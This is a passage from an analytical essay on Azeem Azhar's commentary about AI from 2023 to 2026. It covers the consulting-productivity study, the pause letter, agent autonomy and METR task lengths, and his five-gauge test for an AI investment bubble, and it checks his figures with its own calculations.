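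GPT-3 and GPT-4 were both deep networks, so two large advances had come without the change of approach that Marcus had called for. His concern about trust was harder to dismiss, because GPT-4 still made things up. No direct reply from Azhar to Marcus has surfaced from these years. The closest is Azhar's remark about Gutenberg, in which he concedes the flaws but expects improvement.

On 17 May, in the eight-minute commentary *Azeem on AI* (Azhar, 2023), he returned to Carlota Perez's theory of technological revolutions to consider whether models like GPT-4 would drive a shift across whole economies. He looked at how widely people could apply them, how much they depended on cheap computing and digital data, and how well they fitted existing infrastructure. In Perez's account, a revolution needs a key input that is cheap and plentiful, as oil was for the age of the car. Language models meet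 that condition only while computing power stays affordable. If they did start a revolution of their own, AI's crash would still lie ahead, contrary to what he had suggested in 2017.

### The consultants

Around 1 November 2023, Azhar looked back on ChatGPT's first year in a column for GZERO Media, a publisher of world news. He remembered people greeting the chatbot with "bemused delight", like a new trinket, before it set the largest technology companies scrambling. "Crypto is a bust, and the metaverse is still a pipe dream," he wrote, but today's AI "seems like the real deal". Less than two years earlier, he had named the metaverse and Web 3.0, a plan to rebuild the internet on the technology behind crypto, as two of his three trends for 2022.

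His main evidence was an experiment by Harvard Business School and Boston Consulting Group. Nearly 800 consultants did typical strategy tasks, some with ChatGPT and some without. Azhar reported that the consultants with ChatGPT finished 25.1% faster, and that the weaker half improved the quality of their work by 43%. Forecasters had expected AI to take over routine desk work first and to leave lawyers and consultants alone. He thought the result threw that "received wisdom out the window".

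This was much better evidence than an impression of AutoGPT, because the experiment had a comparison group. But Azhar left out the results of a task that the researchers had designed to fall just beyond the model's abilities. On that task, the consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. He also described the AI as the "garden-variety" kind that people have on their phones, though the consultants had used GPT-4, which most people then had to pay for. AI made skilled people faster and better at some tasks and worse at others that looked much the same, and both findings matter equally to an employer deciding when to trust it.

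Azhar expected workers to use ChatGPT regardless of their companies' security rules, because the personal gain was too large to pass up. He also expected more disputes like that year's Hollywood writers' strike. At Cambridge he had said he was "not a big believer in the idea that robots take jobs". He now wrote that employers would be tempted to replace people with machines, and called the argument over who gets the gains "a fight over power". These positions are compatible, since workers can keep their jobs and still get a smaller share of the gains, but he had become more worried.

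### The pause letter and the extinction warning

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American charity, published an open letter, signed by Marcus, that asked all laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, which Altman signed. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

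Azhar may have responded to either, but any response is hard to find. What he said before and after gives some idea of his views. In the 2022 talk at the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, an audience member asked whether society should slow technology down or speed institutions up. Azhar said slowing down was hard because a country that held back would lose out to competitors, and because the technologies were "tremendously beneficial".

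Neither reason is a strong objection to the letter. A country that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors, but the letter proposed that every laboratory stop together, which was meant to prevent this. The pause would have delayed the benefits by only six months. A stronger objection, which follows naturally from Azhar's point about competition, would have been that the laboratories could not trust one another to comply.

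By November, Azhar was calling for effective national and international governance, though he admitted that nobody yet knew what "effective" meant. He warned that rushed rules could shut out groups that lacked the money to lobby. He noted that Britain was holding an AI safety summit that week, with the aim of creating an international body to assess AI's worst risks, much as the IPCC assesses climate science.

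His emphasis on power was closer to that of some critics of the extinction statement. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Azhar did not go as far, and he accepted that the most worrying risks needed study.

He gave no date for AGI in the column and did not say what GPT-4's successors would be able to do. He doubted that there would be less social turmoil the following year, given "the accelerating pace of technology", but hoped for wider agreement on how to govern AI. He said more about AGI soon afterwards, in an interview that probably dates from early 2024. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Looking Up The AI Exponential with Azeem Azhar*, he agreed with Altman that AGI would probably arrive soon but would matter less than people expected, at least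 at first.

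## What has he said about agents, frontier models and the AI boom since 2024?

It is hard to find dated statements by Azhar from the rest of 2024 and most of 2025 on when AGI would arrive or on reasoning models (language models that work through a problem at length before answering). More of his statements are available from late 2025 onwards, and they concern more practical matters, starting with electricity.

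### Electricity as the limit

In November 2025 Azhar doubted that the industry could build as fast as it planned. Exponential View's *ten things im thinking about ai part 2* (2025) cites the technology analyst Rui Ma's comparison of the power China and the United States would need for AI through 2030. China would need 1–5% as much as it had added in the previous five years, while the United States would need 50–70% as much as it had added. American developers were therefore turning to gas turbines and off-grid solar. Azhar now thought it improbable that clusters of computers drawing 10 gigawatts would exist by 2027, as some forecasters had expected.

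A power shortage would delay larger models. A month earlier, Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) had raised a separate doubt about whether those models would disappoint. The leading laboratories were betting that the same kind of model would keep improving as it grew, but every real-world exponential curve eventually flattens. Azhar's theory of S-curves includes this flattening and assumes that a new technique will then take over. Axios left open how many more doublings the current technique could achieve.

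In the undated podcast episode *What it will take for AI to scale (energy, compute, talent)*, Azhar assumed rapid improvement in AI and examined what could keep that improvement from changing work and life over the following 24 months.

### How long can an agent work?

In February 2026, just after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Azhar called the models "+0.1 upgrades" in issue 560 of Exponential View. Some of their benchmark scores had barely moved, but he thought the only variable that still mattered economically was how long an AI could work on a task and with how much autonomy. This gave him a way to measure progress without defining AGI.

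Azhar cited METR, a research organisation that times skilled people on a set of tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its latest result for GPT-5.2 had nearly doubled. Azhar described watching an agent do ten hours of tedious work in 40 minutes, which counts on METR's scale as a ten-hour task.

His other example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 Claude agents to write one from scratch and mostly left them alone. After two weeks and $20,000, they had produced 100,000 lines of code that could build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor. Opus 4.5, only months older, had passed the test suites but failed on real projects. Azhar described this as a model completing "a two-week engineering task", which confuses the two weeks the agents took with the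 time a human engineer would need. The result is still strong evidence of autonomy, because it's easy to check whether the compiler builds Linux.

He expected to run hundreds of agents as soon as models could "reliably" work for 10 or 20 hours on a task, and thought this was months away. Reliability is a higher bar than METR's headline number. If an agent is equally likely to fail in any hour of work, and *h* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is

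$$P(t) = 0.5^{\,t/h}$$

An agent with an *h* of ten hours fails half of all ten-hour tasks. It needs an *h* of about 66 hours, almost three more doublings, to finish nine out of ten.

### Mini Arnold and other colleagues

Azhar's own agent, Mini Arnold, used $20–30 of tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies bill) a day, or "roughly $5,000 a year", even on the cheapest model available. These figures don't quite agree, since running it every day would cost between $7,300 and $10,950 a year. The $5,000 figure is about right for 250 working days at the lower rate, but he was writing about "agents that never sleep".

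Nine months later, when Azhar and Swedback discussed his team's tools, Azhar said the team spent around $10,000 a month on AI, three-quarters of it on tokens. The tokens came to about $250 a day, enough for eight to twelve Mini Arnolds shared among ten people. If he was running hundreds of agents by then, each must have cost far less than the first. That would fit his 2025 prediction that token prices would fall by orders of magnitude.

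Azhar also ran into constraints other than money. When he first set up several agents, he was waking at 4am to unblock them. He wrote that groups of agents do well when work can be split into parallel streams but break down on tightly sequential tasks. He had built Clade, a system for difficult analysis in which AIs argue until they reach better answers.

By August he was less confident in groups of agents. Azhar and Warren (2026), in *Why one AI is better than four #598*, reported an Anthropic experiment in which four agents had to reach a decision together. The evidence they all shared pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them had the facts that pointed to the right one. After discussion, most model families chose correctly in 17–36% of runs, while a single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, managed about 85% in a group,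 and Azhar and Warren said nobody knew why.

The experiment counts against splitting up evidence that one agent could read in full, so it does not count against Clade, at least if Clade's agents all see the same material. Azhar and Warren had found a related problem in their own work with the writer Rohit Krishnan, where blending several models' answers kept only about a quarter of the good ideas that had come from a single model.

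Azhar also told Swedback that he starts everything he writes on paper, usually with a fountain pen, because AI models "second-guess your thinking if you get to them too quickly". He attributed this to the models getting better. His team had also stopped updating its library of prompts because models could now handle slightly incoherent requests.

### What models could do by late 2026

Other writers' reports from that autumn give context for his expectations. In October, Mollick (2026) described in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* how he gave a few sentences of suggestions to Claude Opus 5.5, which directed other agents to research and draw a set of charts. It did hours of work in minutes and corrected his arithmetic. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026)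 noted in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

AI was also helping to build AI. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) cites Anthropic's figure from May that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. He also cites a METR estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio objects that Anthropic had commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence, shortly before selling shares to the public.

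This bears on Azhar's 2015 argument with Tom Standage about takeoff. AI now speeds up AI research, as takeoff requires, but one year of speed-up is too little evidence to tell whether takeoff will follow. I found no 2026 issue in which Azhar discusses the question.

### Five gauges for a boom

In 2016 Azhar argued that paying customers would prevent another AI winter. By 2025 AI had plenty of customers, but it was unclear whether they were paying enough. On 17 September 2025 Exponential View published "Is AI a bubble?", in which he proposed judging the boom by several indicators at once, as a pilot reads the instruments in a cockpit. Azhar, who sells advice to investors, also used the free essay to offer consultations.

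He defined a bubble as a 50% fall in share values from their peak, lasting at least five years, along with a similar fall in the rate of productive investment. Nobody can confirm a bubble by that definition until years after it bursts, so the gauges are meant to give a warning.

| Gauge | Measure | Earlier booms | AI in September 2025 | Azhar's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic strain | Investment as a share of US GDP | Railways 4%, telecoms about 1% | 0.9% | Green, just |
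| Industry strain | Investment divided by revenue | Railways 2, telecoms just under 4 | About 6 | Amber, nearing red |
| Revenue growth | Time for revenue to double | Railways 3.5 years, telecoms 4.7 | About a year | Green |
| Valuation heat | Share prices divided by yearly earnings | Railways about 20, dot-coms 72 | 32 | Green |
| Funding quality | A judgment of who is paying and on what terms | Heavy debt in railways and telecoms | Mostly the cash of large companies | "Greenish" |

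The first gauge turns amber at 1% and red at 2%. Azhar said a valuation ratio of 50 to 60 would look frothy. For funding, he would worry if companies' own cash covered less than a quarter of investment. His rule was that if two of the five gauges are red, there is a bubble and it is "time to sell up".

The second gauge was the worrying one. Azhar expected about $370 billion of investment in data centres worldwide that year, against generative-AI revenue of about $60 billion:

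$$\frac{\$370\text{ billion}}{\$60\text{ billion}} \approx 6.2$$

Azhar wanted each dollar of investment to bring in 50 cents to a dollar of revenue, but at the time it brought in 16 cents. The result depends heavily on what counts as AI revenue. Morgan Stanley estimated AI revenue for 2025 at $153 billion, which would lower the ratio of investment to revenue to 2.4, close to that of the railways. Azhar acknowledged that his own revenue estimate might be too low. Meta, for example, credited AI with better advertising results, which are not counted as AI sales.

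The ratio also compares a year's investment with a year's sales, though what is built will earn money for longer. Azhar wrote that about a third of the largest cloud companies' investment went into short-lived equipment such as GPUs, and the rest into buildings, power and cooling that last two or three decades. If the $370 billion divides the same way, and the short-lived equipment lasts five years and the rest 25, the yearly cost is about $25 billion for the equipment and $10 billion for the rest, well under the $60 billion in revenue. This leaves out electricity, wages, interest and everything built in earlier years, so it doesn't show a profit, only that a ratio of six can be survivable if sales hold up for the life of the equipment.

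Azhar tested the rule on the railways before the Panic of 1873, the telecoms crash of 2001 and the dot-coms. In the telecoms case, revenue growth and funding quality were both red. All three booms ended badly, and he knew that when he chose the gauges. The rule lacks a test on booms that ended well, which would show how often two gauges turn red without a crash following.

### The case for a bubble

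Azhar began the essay with opposing views. Gary Marcus had called AI a "peak bubble". The Atlantic had warned that investors' excitement might have outrun any near-term productivity gains, and that a crash could be worse than the dot-com one.

The best evidence for their case is in Azhar's own section on funding. Morgan Stanley expected $2.9 trillion in data-centre spending between 2025 and 2028, and thought the largest cloud companies could pay for perhaps half of it from their own cash. Lenders would have to supply most of the rest, including $800 billion from private credit funds. Some borrowers looked fragile. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, had $8 billion of debt, depended on two customers and had already broken the terms of some loans. Its GPUs lost 20–30% of their value each year, so after three years a lender could recover only about a third to a half of what they had cost.

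Azhar also played down an indicator that conflicted with his valuation gauge. The total value of the American stock market had climbed unusually far above GDP, which often happens before a correction. He argued that GDP measures technological gains badly and that large technology companies earn much of their money abroad. Both points are reasonable, but his own gauge was also incomplete, because it covered companies on the Nasdaq exchange, many of them very profitable, and in 2025 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed there.

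He based his defence mostly on the speed of revenue growth. Railway revenue had been growing by 22% a year before the crash and telecoms revenue by 16%, whereas his model put AI companies' revenue growth at 130%. He thought most of the frightening scenarios would take a couple of years to develop.

### The panic in February and the sell-off in November

The first scare came within five months, in early February 2026, when investors alarmed by plans to spend $650 billion on AI took more than $1 trillion off the value of large technology companies. Azhar called this an overreaction by people who thought linearly. He argued that the companies had more demand than they could supply. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had admitted having to choose between giving computing power to cloud customers and using it for Microsoft's own products. Azhar wrote that after more people had seen what agents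 could do, it would look as though the companies "didn't spend enough".

A shortage proves that customers want AI at today's prices, but it doesn't prove that those prices will cover the next round of building. On that question, Azhar cited work with the research group Epoch AI that found a viable gross margin in running frontier models. The margin excludes the cost of developing the models, which he called relentless because each new one loses its value within months.

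The spending plans would also put his first gauge well into amber. If 70% of the $650 billion went to the United States, the share he had assumed for 2025, it would equal about 1.5% of US GDP. In September he had not expected the figure to reach 1.6% until 2030.

A larger sell-off began in the autumn. AI shares were already falling when the Democrats won the midterm elections, and the Nasdaq 100 had its worst day since March 2020. Reports about the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then added to the turmoil. On 10 November Azhar told readers the sell-off was "a flight to quality, not a collapse". He expected Democrats to make data centres more expensive, which would favour the largest cloud companies, and he called "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave the weak link. He thought an Anthropic share sale at a sensible price would steady the sector.

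He again cited revenue as evidence. AI companies had taken in $188 billion in the twelve months to October, and sales were now running at $345 billion a year. That was 4.2 times the rate of a year earlier, so sales had been doubling in just under six months. This growth puts the third gauge deeper into green than in 2025. Dividing February's $650 billion by the $188 billion gives a rough ratio of 3.5 for the second gauge, down from 6.2, though the two investment figures do not cover exactly the same companies.

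These numbers are good evidence that demand had not collapsed, but weaker evidence of a flight to quality, which depends on where investors were moving their money.

He was also too relaxed about Anthropic. Its growth had dropped from 147% a quarter to 45%, and Azhar said the first number was the outlier, since 45% was about the pace of the whole AI economy. But he also reported that Anthropic had grown by about 1,000% in a year, or elevenfold. If the 147% and 45% quarters both fell within that year, the average growth factor in the other two was

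$$\sqrt{\frac{11}{2.47 \times 1.45}} \approx 1.75$$

So Anthropic typically grew by about 75% in those quarters, and 45% was a slowdown even without the outlier. Growth of 45% a quarter is still very fast, equal to more than quadrupling every year.

The day before, the economics writer Noah Smith had posted a conversation with him, *Noah Smith and Azeem Azhar discuss the AI boom* (Smith and Azhar, 2026). Smith had published "AI vs. the railroads" in October and wanted to talk about a possible bust. He wrote afterwards that he didn't think they had reached any firm conclusions. The railways are an awkward precedent for both optimists and pessimists, because they transformed the American economy but ruined many of their investors. In a New York Times article on 17 November, Azhar discussed who would bear the cost of the boom if it did not burst.

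At the end of the month, his team supplied the missing comparison with booms that ended well. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) drew on Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies, about 200 of which had booms that required heavy construction. Three in four of those booms ended in a bust, with share prices falling by a median of 58% within three years of the peak. AI resembled the booms that went bust in two ways: investors could buy shares in companies that worked only on AI, and outside money, much of it debt, was paying for the construction.

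Unlike them, it already had customers. Warren and Gildea estimated that revenue from AI infrastructure covered 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres then in service. That revenue would have to grow by 64% a year, or about 13% a quarter, to cover the cost of the data centres that companies had committed to for the next two years. Azhar had just put the growth of total AI revenue at 43% a quarter, well above that rate, but Anthropic's growth had already slowed by much more than a drop from 43% to 13%.
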